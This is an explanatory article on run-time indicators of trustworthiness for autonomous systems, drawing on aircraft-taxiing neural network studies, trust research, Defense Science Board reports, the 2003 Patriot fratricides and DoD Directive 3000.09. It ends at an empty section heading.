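# Run-time trustworthiness indicators for autonomous systems

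## What is a run-time trustworthiness indicator, and why is testing before use not enough?

A run-time trustworthiness indicator is a signal, available while an autonomous system is operating, that gives evidence about whether people can still rely on the system for its current task under current conditions. An autonomous system, such as a driverless car, a pilotless aircraft or a software agent, chooses among courses of action by itself to reach a goal, whereas an automatic system follows fixed rules. Testing before release is not enough because it shows how the system behaved in the conditions the testers chose, and the weather, the sensors, the task or an opponent's actions may differ from those conditions after release.

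An aircraft that steers itself along a runway is a simple example. A camera films the runway, a neural network (a program that engineers fit to example images instead of writing its rules by hand) estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers to reduce that distance. Suppose the system passes its tests on clear mornings and then has to taxi at dusk on a wet runway. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of dusk in a flight simulator, using a network trained only on images recorded between 8 am and noon. After about 6:20 pm the aircraft consistently failed to taxi down the runway, although no part of it had broken and the morning results were still correct for mornings. A wet runway would be another difference from the test conditions, and the morning results can't show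 how much it would matter.

### Terms

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system for a task when they would lose something if it failed. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system that justify such reliance, whatever anyone believes about them. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, requires a trustworthy system to behave as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and unpredictable events. Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, also distinguish the user's trust from the system's trustworthiness, and add that a system must be both trustworthy and recognisable as trustworthy.

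Operational trustworthiness is narrower, covering only how far reliance is justified for the current task in the current conditions. The taxiing aircraft has a lot of it at ten in the morning and very little at seven in the evening, even though the software is the same. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness. Letting the aircraft taxi at seven because it did well all morning is overtrust, while insisting on a tug at ten is undertrust.

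Design time covers everything before release, including specification, construction and testing. Run time is the period in which the system does its work. Sifakis distinguishes the two by what can be known in each. Engineers can provide maps, goals and descriptions of the objects the system will meet at design time, but no one can detect a failure or an intrusion, or estimate how the actual surroundings behave, until run time. The operational design domain is the stated range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested the system, for instance "this runway, clear weather, 8 am to noon".

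A monitor computes a run-time indicator and raises a warning when the indicator crosses a threshold. It can err by warning when the system is fit for the task (a false alarm) or by failing to warn when it is not (a missed failure). Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, measured both errors on simulated taxiing. They took a network trained in clear weather and ran it under an overcast sky. The network's position estimate revealed only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was 2 metres or more from the centreline. A separate statistical monitor caught 99% of them, but it also raised a warning in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit. The first result matters more here because it rules out the simplest kind of indicator, the learned component's ordinary output, which may look normal even when the component fails in unfamiliar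 conditions.

### The Defense Science Board's argument

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, argued for indicators in its *Summer Study on Autonomy*. Whoever sends a system on a mission must trust it, and so must everyone else whose decisions affect its use. Designers therefore have to build in competence, reliability and integrity, and establish them at design time. But once the system is in the field, its operational trustworthiness will vary with context, which the Board calls "inevitable". So the system also needs indicators that let people or other machines determine whether it is still inside its "envelope of competence", and act if it is not.

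Run-time indicators and testing before use do not replace each other. Good indicators on a badly designed system would mostly produce warnings. The Board also asks that someone be able to deal with the variation, so a warning that arrives when nobody can intervene is not enough. Operators, commanders, designers, testers, lawmakers and the American public all need such assurance. One barrier to trust that the Board names is a machine's inability to detect that it has left the conditions its designers assumed.

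This is the Board's expert judgement, informed by briefings on military and commercial programmes. The taxiing experiments support its premise that fitness varies with context. The Board's reasoning does not settle the separate empirical question of whether indicators can track that variation well enough to act on.

Starting from the same premise, the Defense Science Board described a different life cycle for a system. In the conventional sequence, a military buyer writes requirements, a contractor builds the system, testers run developmental and then operational tests, and the system goes into service. The Board's version is a loop. Experiments and early doctrine lead to requirements, then to design, development, testing, training, operations and maintenance, and people use what they learn in operation to revise the doctrine and the system and to guide further tests. Modelling and simulation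 take place throughout the cycle, as does red teaming, in which an independent group attacks the system as an adversary would.

Testing therefore has to continue for as long as the system is in service. The Board wanted military operators to use test techniques in their routine training and the test community to stay involved throughout that time. Its loop does not specify how far a run of bad readings should reduce confidence in an earlier judgement that the system was safe. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) addresses this question for autonomous taxiing, using safety measurements to revise the risk assessment.

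### Why a test result does not carry over to the present moment

The simplest reason testing before use is not enough is that conditions in use differ from those tested, often in ways nobody anticipated. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) reports more than 4,000 simulated runs of an experimental Boeing system, each with a random time between 6 am and 6 pm and random clouds, rain and starting position. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there until the 30-second run ended. It passed in 55.2% of the runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

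Some of the causes were unsurprising, such as dim early light and a crossing runway that interrupted the painted lines. But on clear days, the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon, and performance rose and fell as the shadow moved across it. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the swings disappeared. At two in the afternoon, the system did better under dark cloud than under a clear sky, which few people would have predicted when listing hard cases to test.

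Darkness can make a vision-based controller perform worse or better. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a starting position from which an aircraft completes its taxi in the morning but runs off the runway at night. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) reports that, unexpectedly, the aircraft sometimes did better at night because the camera no longer picked up parts of the runway that could mislead the network. An operational design domain defined in everyday words, such as "daylight" or "good visibility", is therefore a coarse guide, since a system can be unfit to operate inside it and sometimes work well outside it.

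The system itself also changes. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, a camera knocked slightly out of alignment made the aircraft fail consistently. Updates also mean that earlier test results no longer apply to the system, even when they improve it. Fremont and colleagues retrained the Boeing network on the same number of images from a wider variety of conditions, and in the best version the share of runs that ended off the runway fell from 9.1% to 0.6%. That version still could not handle the runway intersection.

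Testing before use is even less adequate for systems that keep learning in service, because they can change without anyone announcing a new version. The Defense Science Board expected such systems to "outgrow" their initial verification. Chance and colleagues point out that most existing standards assume a path from fixed requirements through design and testing to deployment, which is a poor fit for these systems. They call for run-time monitoring of any system whose functions evolve.

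Opponents are harder to test for than weather because they look for gaps in the testing and can choose the single worst condition, while test scores average over conditions the testers selected. The Defense Science Board mentions deception, direct force and the spoofing of satellite navigation, as well as a slower attack in which an adversary stages misleading situations so that a learning system draws the wrong lessons. Run-time indicators are also vulnerable. Luo and colleagues concede that an unconstrained adversary could always choose a change that escapes detection, whatever the detection method, though they think such changes are unlikely in practice.

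The retraining result is good evidence that more testing helps, since wider coverage removed most of the runway departures. But Sifakis doubts that more testing can solve the whole problem. He objects to carmakers who treat an extremely large number of passed tests as sufficient evidence, and argues that the effects of harmful events depend on conditions too complex to enumerate.

Even if testers could cover every condition, somebody or something would still have to establish at run time which condition holds. The crew can learn from a test how the aircraft behaves with a crooked camera, but not that the camera became crooked this morning. It is also possible to leave too much to run time. Chance and colleagues accept run-time data as a source of confidence but warn of the danger in carrying too much unresolved risk into a live system.

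### What an indicator has to contain

Test scores, explanations and logs resemble run-time indicators but serve different purposes. A test score summarises past runs. The 55.2% above is an average over many times of day and sky conditions, so it is a poor guide to a run that begins at two o'clock with the shadow in view. An explanation gives the reasons for an action, and can do so accurately even when those reasons rest on an error, as when the aircraft steered left because the network wrongly placed it a metre to the right of the line. A log records what happened for investigators. The Defense Science Board wanted systems to keep such a record, but treated it as a separate need from the anticipatory indicators that let teammates predict what a machine will do.

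Counting successes during operation is not enough either. Luo and colleagues give the example of a bolt that slowly loosens but still works until it falls out, so there are no failures on record before then.

To be of use, an indicator has to specify which task it concerns, under which conditions it holds, over what period, and with what uncertainty. The one that Asaadi and colleagues built for taxiing does all four. It is the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline:

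- The task is following the line. Obstacles on the runway are a separate safety concern, and a high value is no evidence that the way ahead is clear.
- Present conditions enter through the current camera image and through a check for images unlike those from which the network learned. When the check finds one, the monitor places less confidence in what the image implies about the aircraft's position.
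- The period is the present moment plus a forecast of about two seconds. The engineers derived it from the time the aircraft would need to run off the side of the runway after crossing the 2-metre limit.
- The uncertainty is in the number itself. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the system no longer counts the taxi as assured.

The 30% was an engineering judgement, a compromise between the risk of leaving the runway and the nuisance of stopping too often. Software then turned the values into commands to continue, slow down or stop.

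The period is the easiest item to leave out, and it can determine whether a warning was right. Luo and colleagues' monitor compares images from successive taxi runs, so its evidence builds up over many runs, and they did not intend it to trigger an intervention within a single one. In the dusk experiment, it raised its alert at 5:12 pm on average, 68 minutes before the consistent failures began. That is a timely warning for a dispatcher planning the evening's movements, but it could be a false alarm for a crew in the middle of a run at 5:15, whose aircraft may still be tracking the line well. An older detection method in the same experiment raised its alert at 7:25 pm on average, too late for both the dispatcher and the crew.

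## What does it mean that trust in an autonomous system has several dimensions?

Saying that trust is multidimensional means that a person can have good reason to rely on a system in one respect and poor reason in another. Evidence about one respect may be useless for judging the other. For example, knowing the probability that a taxiing aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline does not help predict whether it will obey an order to stop or whether it is heading for the right hangar. The Defense Science Board describes trust as "complex and multidimensional". Researchers agree that trust has several dimensions, but they divide it differently because they are trying to explain different things.

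### Ability, benevolence and integrity

One influential division comes from research on workplaces and has nothing to do with machines. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control it. They wanted to explain why one particular person in an organisation trusts another. Apart from a general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person, they trace the answer to qualities that the first person perceives in the second:

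- Ability is skill within a specific domain. A gifted analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer.
- Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable.

Mayer and colleagues' main example is an employee choosing a mentor. If the employee confides a mistake, an able and honest mentor with no attachment to them might use it in whatever way helps the company most. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works could harm the employee's career. These qualities can therefore vary independently, and a lack of any one of them can undermine trust. They also separate trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees won't risk bringing any because they expect to be punished.

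Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, tested the model in the setting it was designed for, through a 14-month field study of employees' trust in top management. A more acceptable appraisal system raised that trust, and perceived ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the effect. The study did not test trust in machines. Ability applies readily to them, but benevolence is harder to apply because the model's definition of trust covers only parties that people perceive as acting with volition, and a steering controller has no good or ill will toward anyone.

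In *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, Devitt (2018) uses a simpler division from management research, between competence and integrity. She suggests that integrity may belong to the engineers, designers and companies behind a system. On that view, the system doesn't need to convey anything about integrity to its users, as long as people can honestly report its technical specifications to regulators and other experts. If Devitt is right, run-time indicators can't cover this part of trust, because no reading from a vehicle is evidence about its manufacturer's honesty.

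### Performance, process and purpose

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) starts with cases in which people trusted automation too much or too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to intervene as it crashed their Airbus A320. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned. Paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped. Lee and See wanted designers to help people rely on imperfect automation when, and only when, it deserves reliance, so they sorted trust by the information that supports it.

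Performance information describes what the automation does, including its record so far. Process information describes how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose information describes why its designers made it and whether people are using it as intended. Lee and See match ability with performance, integrity with process, and benevolence with purpose.

Benevolence is much easier to apply to a machine when it is interpreted as purpose, which in this sense is close to the operational design domain. A controller's goodwill can't be measured, but whether it is operating under the conditions it was trained for often can be. For example, if an aircraft's network was trained on morning images, a clock is enough to establish that taxiing at seven in the evening falls outside those conditions.

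People also use one kind of information to infer another. They may infer from a good record that the mechanism is sound, or infer what the mechanism must be like from the designer's aims. These inferences can be wrong. For example, someone who sees an aircraft taxi well in the morning may wrongly conclude that its network can cope with dusk. According to Lee and See, trust based on several kinds of information tends to be stable, while trust based on the record alone is fragile.

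Psychologists have continued this line of research. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed experiments from 2002 to 2013 on what influences people's trust in automation. Such work explains why people trust, which is more useful to display designers than to engineers who have to assess the machine. Chance and colleagues suggest that performance, process and purpose may be too broad for practical assessment, and use eight categories instead: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ease of regulation and ethical behaviour. Their list is for people who check systems against standards. They also warn that these qualities may conflict. For example, frequent radio reports help operators follow a military drone but also make it easier for an enemy to find.

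### The Board's barriers to trust

The Board bases its claim that trust is multidimensional on a 2013 article on trust in automation by Hoffman and three colleagues. They write about people and machines working together, and stress that trust keeps changing as the work goes on. Two of them, Johnson and Bradshaw, also worked on coactive design, an approach to designing for people and robots that depend on each other in a joint task. The Board draws on that work for several of its requirements, including that teammates be able to redirect a machine. Such properties also depend on things outside the machine. For example, if the radio link breaks, nobody can redirect the machine, even though its software is unchanged.

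The Board names six barriers that can undermine good design once people and machines work as a team. One is that machines sense and reason differently from people. A machine may have different sensors and data from its teammates, and so make different assumptions about the same scene. Its algorithms may also reach a decision in a way no person would. One example is the aircraft whose steering varied with its own shadow. A human pilot would hardly notice the shadow and so would not expect it to cause trouble.

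Poor awareness of self and surroundings is another barrier. Self-awareness ranges from tracking the battery level to detecting that conditions no longer match the design assumptions. Awareness of surroundings ranges from detecting ice on a wing or a jammed radio to detecting false satellite-navigation signals that an adversary designed to look genuine. The Board adds that the machine must also adapt to the changes it detects.

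Under a single heading, the Board groups four properties that a machine may lack:

- Observability means that teammates can see the machine's relevant state and what it is doing.
- Predictability means that they can anticipate what it will do next.
- Directability means that they can intervene in time to correct or stop it.
- Auditability means that, afterwards, the machine can supply an unaltered and comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its actions.

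A team may also lack a mutual understanding of its goals. In many airliner accidents of the 1990s that involved automation, the crew had one goal and the flight computer another. For example, the crew might be trying to stay on the glide slope (the descent path to the runway) while the computer was executing a go-around (a climb away from an abandoned landing). Every component could be working in such a case, so indicators of component health would give no warning. Better training helps, but the Board expects that future machines will also need more awareness of the operator's goals.

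Ineffective interfaces slow communication when time is short. The Board gives the example of pointing and clicking with a mouse, and suggests natural-language processing and clearer visual displays as improvements.

The last barrier is that a machine can keep learning after it is fielded, and may then stop behaving as its teammates expect. The Board proposes giving teammates a history of the machine's training and experience, comparable to a soldier's service record and rank. Alternatively, people and machines could rehearse missions together so each learns what to expect of the other. These are experts' proposals, and the Board does not rank the barriers by how much harm they cause.

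### Which dimensions can an indicator follow?

Lee and See describe trust as having high temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in capability. It has high functional specificity when it attaches to one function or mode, such as lane keeping, and not to the vehicle as a whole. An indicator can support trust of this kind only if the dimension changes during a mission and leaves some trace in data available to the machine. Sorted by those two conditions, the dimensions look like this:

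| Dimension | Can it change within a mission? | Can the machine measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Competence at the current task | Yes, with light, weather, damage or interference | Often, by comparing sensors with each other and inputs with training data |
| The machine's own condition | Yes | Easily for battery level, less easily for a slightly crooked camera |
| Awareness of surroundings | Yes | Fairly well for ice or jamming, poorly for convincing false signals |
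| Observability and directability | Yes, when a link fails | The link, yes; whether a person is watching and ready to act, only in part |
| Predictability to teammates | Yes, when it changes mode or plan | Poorly, because it depends on what they expect |
| Fit with the commander's intent | Yes, when the situation or plan changes | Only where someone has stated the intent in a form software can check |
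| Effects of learning | Yes, if learning continues in use | The fact of a change, yes; whether it is an improvement, only with further evidence |
| Auditability | Seldom, for example if a recorder fails | Whether the recorder works, yes; whether people can follow the record, no |
| Quality of the interface | Seldom, though changing workload can expose its faults | Response times, yes; whether people understand it, poorly |
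| Integrity of the makers | Hardly ever | No |

Competence is the most promising dimension for an indicator to track. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, recommends giving a system only as much authority as its demonstrated competency justifies, given the circumstances and the possible consequences. Aviation regulators already do something similar over long periods, letting airlines fly twin-engine aircraft further from diversion airports as confidence in the engines' reliability grows. A run-time indicator would allow a system's authority to be adjusted during a single mission, but the adjustments would only be as good as the indicator's measure of competence. The statistical monitor for taxiing, for instance, missed very few failures but raised many false alarms.

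Fit with the commander's intent, the purpose behind an order, is much harder to measure. Suppose a commander sends a drone to photograph a bridge because a convoy will cross it at noon, and at eleven the convoy takes another road. The drone's camera, navigation and radio all work, so every indicator of competence stays high, but the flight no longer serves any purpose. Software can check the drone's plan against a boundary, a time window or a list of permitted targets, but not against a purpose that nobody entered.

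The Board hopes for machines that infer the commander's intent and act on it in situations that neither designer nor operator foresaw. It still reserves changes to mission parameters and rules of engagement for humans. Inferring intent would let a machine do more, but it would not by itself provide a reliable indicator that the machine's goal matches the commander's. A machine that had inferred the wrong goal would compare its plan with that goal and find a good match. Frequent operator overrides are some evidence of a mismatch, though operators may also override a machine because they are too cautious. Asking the commander is more dependable, but it takes time and a working communications link.

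### Why one score misleads

Suppose engineers rate two drones from 0 to 1 on perception, navigation and communications. Drone A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and drone B scores 0.7 on all three. Both average 0.7, yet they suit different missions. Drone A is better for photographing a fixed site and bringing the pictures home, because that mission hardly requires a radio. Drone B is better for escorting a convoy whose leader may redirect the drone at any moment.

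A task-weighted score brings the mission into the calculation. Each rating is multiplied by a weight for its importance to the task, the weights add up to 1, and the score is the sum of the products. With illustrative weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for photography and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) for the escort, the possible scores are:

| Rule | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted for photography | 0.84 | 0.70 |
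| Weighted for escort | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.34 |

If communications has weight *w* and the other two ratings share the rest, drone A scores 0.9 − 0.6*w*, while drone B scores 0.7 whatever the weights. Drone A scores higher when *w* is below one third. The drones tie in the plain average because equal weights set *w* at exactly one third.

A serious weakness of weighting is that a high rating can hide a failure. If drone A's radio fails completely, its photography score falls only from 0.84 to 0.81. Hiding that failure is harmless if the drone never needs the radio, but dangerous if an order to abort has to arrive by radio. A weighted sum is appropriate when strength in one respect makes up for weakness in another, such as when a good position fix from the camera compensates for poor satellite reception.

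Using the minimum rating is right when the task needs every dimension and none can stand in for another. Mayer and colleagues say that a lack of any one quality can undermine trust, which favours a rule like this, but they don't treat it as settled. They describe a manager of doubtful integrity who is devoted to one employee, conclude that the employee may or may not trust the manager, and leave open how low each quality can fall. With machines, the obvious mistake is to include dimensions the task does not need. A minimum over all three ratings would raise a false alarm by ruling out drone A for photography because of a radio it will not use.

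The minimum can also overstate the chance of success. If the ratings are probabilities that each function will work throughout the mission, the chance that all three will work is at most the lowest rating and can be much lower. Drone B's ratings are all 0.7, so this chance is 0.7 if the failures always coincide and 0.34 if they are independent. If the failures never coincide, their probabilities of 0.3 each add up to 0.9, leaving a 0.1 chance that all three functions will work. A jammer that blocks satellite navigation and the radio together makes failures coincide, so engineers need to know the causes of failure as well as the three ratings.

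Ratings should be reported separately, as a vector, when the recipients have different tasks or when the best response depends on which rating has fallen. For example, poor navigation may be a reason to slow down, while a weakening radio signal may be a reason to return within range. Work on machine self-confidence, a system's computed estimate of its own ability to complete a task, also separates that estimate into factors. But a vector takes longer to read than a single number, and only experiments can show how well people use a vector under pressure.

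An automatic switch needs a yes-or-no answer. One reasonable procedure is to set a floor for each dimension that the task requires, discard any system that falls below a floor, and use weights only to rank the rest. With a floor of 0.6 on communications, drone A is ruled out for the escort, however high its perception rating. For photography, with floors of 0.6 on perception and navigation alone, both drones qualify and drone A ranks higher on the weighted score. The ratings still need a common meaning, such as the probability of meeting a stated standard for a stated period, because otherwise a 0.7 for perception and a 0.7 for navigation are not comparable.

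### Tate's objection to talk of trust

Tate (2021) objects to much of this vocabulary in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. He argues that it is not useful to speak of trust in AI as a single thing, and he thinks designers cannot "build in" any important kind of trust through design choices and testing.

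His reason is that different people need different things, but the word "trust" is used for all of them. Commanders need justified confidence in a system before they authorise its use. Operators need to rely on it appropriately, which also depends on training and familiarity. Members of the public respond partly to the psychology of trust. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators.

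Tate proposes replacing the term "trust" with "assured trustworthiness" and "appropriate reliance". A system is trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids undesirable behaviour when people use it correctly, and that the people who work with it will dependably use it correctly. It is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. That confidence comes from an assurance case, a set of explicit arguments backed by evidence, which extends the idea of a safety case to qualities other than safety. A developer would state which people need evidence for which claim, and at what level of confidence, instead of asking for "trust".

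The objection is valid against a single trust score, and also against some of the Board's language. The Board wants indicators to serve everyone from operators to the American public, as though one kind of signal could satisfy them all. A navigation warning that helps an operator would be of little use to a legislator deciding whether to fund the programme.

Tate's argument is weaker against accounts that already divide trust. Mayer and colleagues and Lee and See ask which qualities or information support trust, while Tate asks whose trust is at stake, and a developer needs to answer both questions. Tate also keeps a role for trust in the ordinary sense. He accepts that the performance of a human-machine team often depends directly on the person's propensity to rely on the machine, and his definition of trustworthiness includes correct use by people. His example is a self-driving car that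 may suddenly require decisive action from a driver after hours of boredom. Because people are bad at that task, he does not count such a car as trustworthy, however well its software works.

He also observes that safety, cybersecurity, reliability and effectiveness are inextricably linked in a self-driving car. The entries in a vector therefore should not be read as independent facts, but separate readings are still needed because a loss of navigation and a loss of communications may call for different responses.

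Run-time indicators also have a use under Tate's proposal, because an authority that approves a system for specified contexts has to rely on someone or something to detect when the system is no longer in one of them.

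## What evidence do designers, operators and commanders each need?

Designers need to know which of their assumptions failed and how often. Operators need to know whether to step in now, and commanders whether the mission is still worth its risk. The three groups also have different amounts of time to act and worry about different mistakes. The times in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates.

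| Role | Decision | Time available | Evidence that would change it | Error to avoid most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | What to fix or redesign | Days to months | Which assumption failed, how often, and in which conditions | Repairing one visible case and leaving its cause in place |
| Tester | Whether test results cover the proposed use | Days to months | Conditions met in service that the tests left out, and changes to the system | Vouching for conditions that nobody tested |
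| Operator | Whether to let the system continue, take over or stop it | Seconds to minutes | A loss of fitness for the current task, the time left to act, and which functions still work | Intervening too late or, with a weapon, letting it fire at the wrong target |
| Commander | Whether to start, continue or call off the mission, and with which units | Minutes to hours | The chance of success, the harm if it fails, and whether other units have the same problem | Committing several units that one cause could disable together |
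| Official or lawmaker | Whether to permit, fund or restrict the system | Months to years | Rates of serious harm, breaches of the rules, independent findings | Approving it on the strength of a good demonstration |

### One jammed drone

Suppose an unarmed drone patrols a road north of a military base, 300 metres from a civilian air corridor that it must not enter. A jammer drowns out the satellite-navigation signal. The drone goes on estimating its position from its motion sensors, but the error in that estimate can grow by 1 metre every second. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

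The operator therefore has at most 300 seconds before the drone might be inside the corridor. A message such as "satellite navigation lost" doesn't include that figure, so the operator would have to work it out under pressure. The message also doesn't help the operator decide what to do. Steering by landmarks requires a working camera and control radio. If the jammer has also blocked the radio, nobody can take over, and the outcome depends on the drone's fallback, such as flying home by compass.

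How sure the operator must be before taking over depends on how much harm a needless takeover and a failure would each do. Let *p* be the probability that the drone will fail unless the operator takes over. If a needless takeover does 1 unit of harm through lost surveillance and a failure does 20, taking over is better once 20*p* exceeds 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is about 5%. A rise in the indicator from 2% to 10% should therefore change the operator's decision, but a rise from 30% to 60% should not, because the operator should already have taken over.

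The commander has to work out whether the problem is confined to this drone. If navigation receivers break down independently about once in 1,000 flight hours, the chance that a particular second drone will lose its receiver in the same minute is about 1 in 60,000. Two losses within a minute probably have a common cause. It could be a jammer, which would affect every receiver in range that uses those signals, or a faulty update, which would affect one model of drone wherever it flies. To tell which, the commander needs reports from several units, with the time, place and software version in each.

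The decision to continue also depends on the purpose of the patrol. If the patrol is routine, the commander will probably bring the drone home. But if a supply convoy is due on the road in twenty minutes and the alternative is to send soldiers ahead on foot, losing the drone may be an acceptable risk. The operator may not know about the convoy, so the information on the operator's display isn't enough to make this decision.

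Designers need flight logs so that they can check their assumptions after the flights. Suppose the engineers assumed that the motion sensors would only have to bridge outages of up to 30 seconds. Records of 400 flights contain 14 outages, 5 of which lasted longer than that, so the assumption failed on 1.25% of flights. But if all 5 took place among the 40 flights nearest the enemy, it failed on 12.5% of those flights. Engineers also need records of uneventful flights to calculate these rates, and incident reports would leave those flights out. A rate like this becomes a safety performance indicator once engineers give it a threshold and tie it to a claim in the safety case.

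A tester would then check whether any trial had included a five-minute outage, and arrange one if not. An aviation official would want to know whether the drone entered the corridor, how close other drones came, and whether the unit followed its rules.

The Defense Science Board lists rapid decisions and intermittent communications among the conditions in which autonomy is most valuable to the military. In those conditions, an operator also has the least time to read an indicator and is least likely to receive it.

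### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks flying objects, a computer classifies them, and the battery fires missiles at those classified as threats. The crew can approve each engagement or let the computer fire unless they stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

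The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

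The crew could not see the wider air traffic. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. The inquiry thought that with a fuller picture they would probably have recognised a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working, or at least held fire while someone checked. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they had to cover types from around the world. The crew had trained on generic threats but not on recognising false alarms.

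On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The crew received an order to bring their launchers to a ready state. The battery was in automatic mode, so the computer then fired without an order to do so.

The crews' displays showed how the computer had classified a track, but not how often such classifications were wrong. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft fly past for every real anti-radiation missile, and the computer recognises every missile but mislabels 1 aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. There will then be one false missile label for every true one, so a crew that sees the label should put the chance of a real missile at only 50%, even though the computer is right about 99.9% of the aircraft. The missing transponder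 reply should raise that estimate, but only slightly if friendly transponders often fail to answer.

The real figures for 2003 are not public in that form, but a 2005 report on Patriot's performance by a Defense Science Board task force indicates the scale. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with about 60 Patriot fire units. Batteries therefore had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, and even a very small error rate could lead a battery to fire on one. The task force also found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises.

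John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army and later studied the shootings, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people in the programme already had some of the missing evidence. Operational tests had shown that the computer could misclassify tracks. Neither the software nor the training adequately addressed the problem, and crews learned to rely on the automatic mode. On his account, operators never received what the testers knew in a form they could use in the minute available.

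Commanders also had too little evidence. The task force found that air-defence units shared and compared their tracks much less well than planners assumed, and that a battery could be largely on its own. After 23 March, commanders needed to know whether other batteries were prone to similar mistakes. The F/A-18 was lost ten days later because of a different misclassification, so a fix that only stopped aircraft from being mistaken for anti-radiation missiles would not have saved it.

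The task force wanted operators to have more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley doubted that adding a human supervisor would be enough. Like the bored driver in Tate's example, a crew that has spent hours watching is poorly prepared to step in, and it needs expertise to know when to do so. His argument also applies to indicators. A display that read "this label is wrong half the time" would have given the crew that fired on the Tornado a reason to hesitate, but they would still have needed to know what to check next, and someone to ask.

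### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human input once activated, and semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to the patrol drone.

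Its testing rules define failure broadly, to include software errors, malfunctions, jamming, decoys, lost communications, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Testers must use realistic conditions, with adversaries who adapt, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first round of operational testing, developers must test that further changes have not weakened critical safety features. The military service that owns the weapon must also provide monitoring to detect changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more tests.

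The operator interface must be readily understandable to trained people, give "transparent feedback on system status", and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This fallback depends on a run-time condition, but the directive lets developers decide how the weapon will detect that it is about to exceed a limit.

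Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive requires commanders to use a weapon consistently with its design, testing and certification, and requires the services to train them in its limitations under realistic conditions. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that monitoring is in place to detect changes in the environment, the data inputs or how people use the weapon. The directive exempts several classes of weapon from this review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks by targeting equipment and not people. Patriot-type missile defence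 appears to fit that description. Exempt systems must still meet the testing and interface requirements, but nobody at that level has to check their monitoring. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

Of the things missing in 2003, the directive covers testing best. It requires testing against adaptive enemies in realistic conditions, and anyone who followed it would have to teach crews about a known tendency to misclassify aircraft. It is weaker on what an operator sees. "System status" could mean that the radar is on and the launchers are loaded, and a Patriot display could have shown all of that correctly while the computer mistook a Tornado for a missile. The text does not clearly require developers to show how reliable the current classification is. The monitoring requirement mainly helps testers and designers, who can order more trials,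 and would not by itself help a crew with a minute to decide.

### Does the 2023 version still apply?

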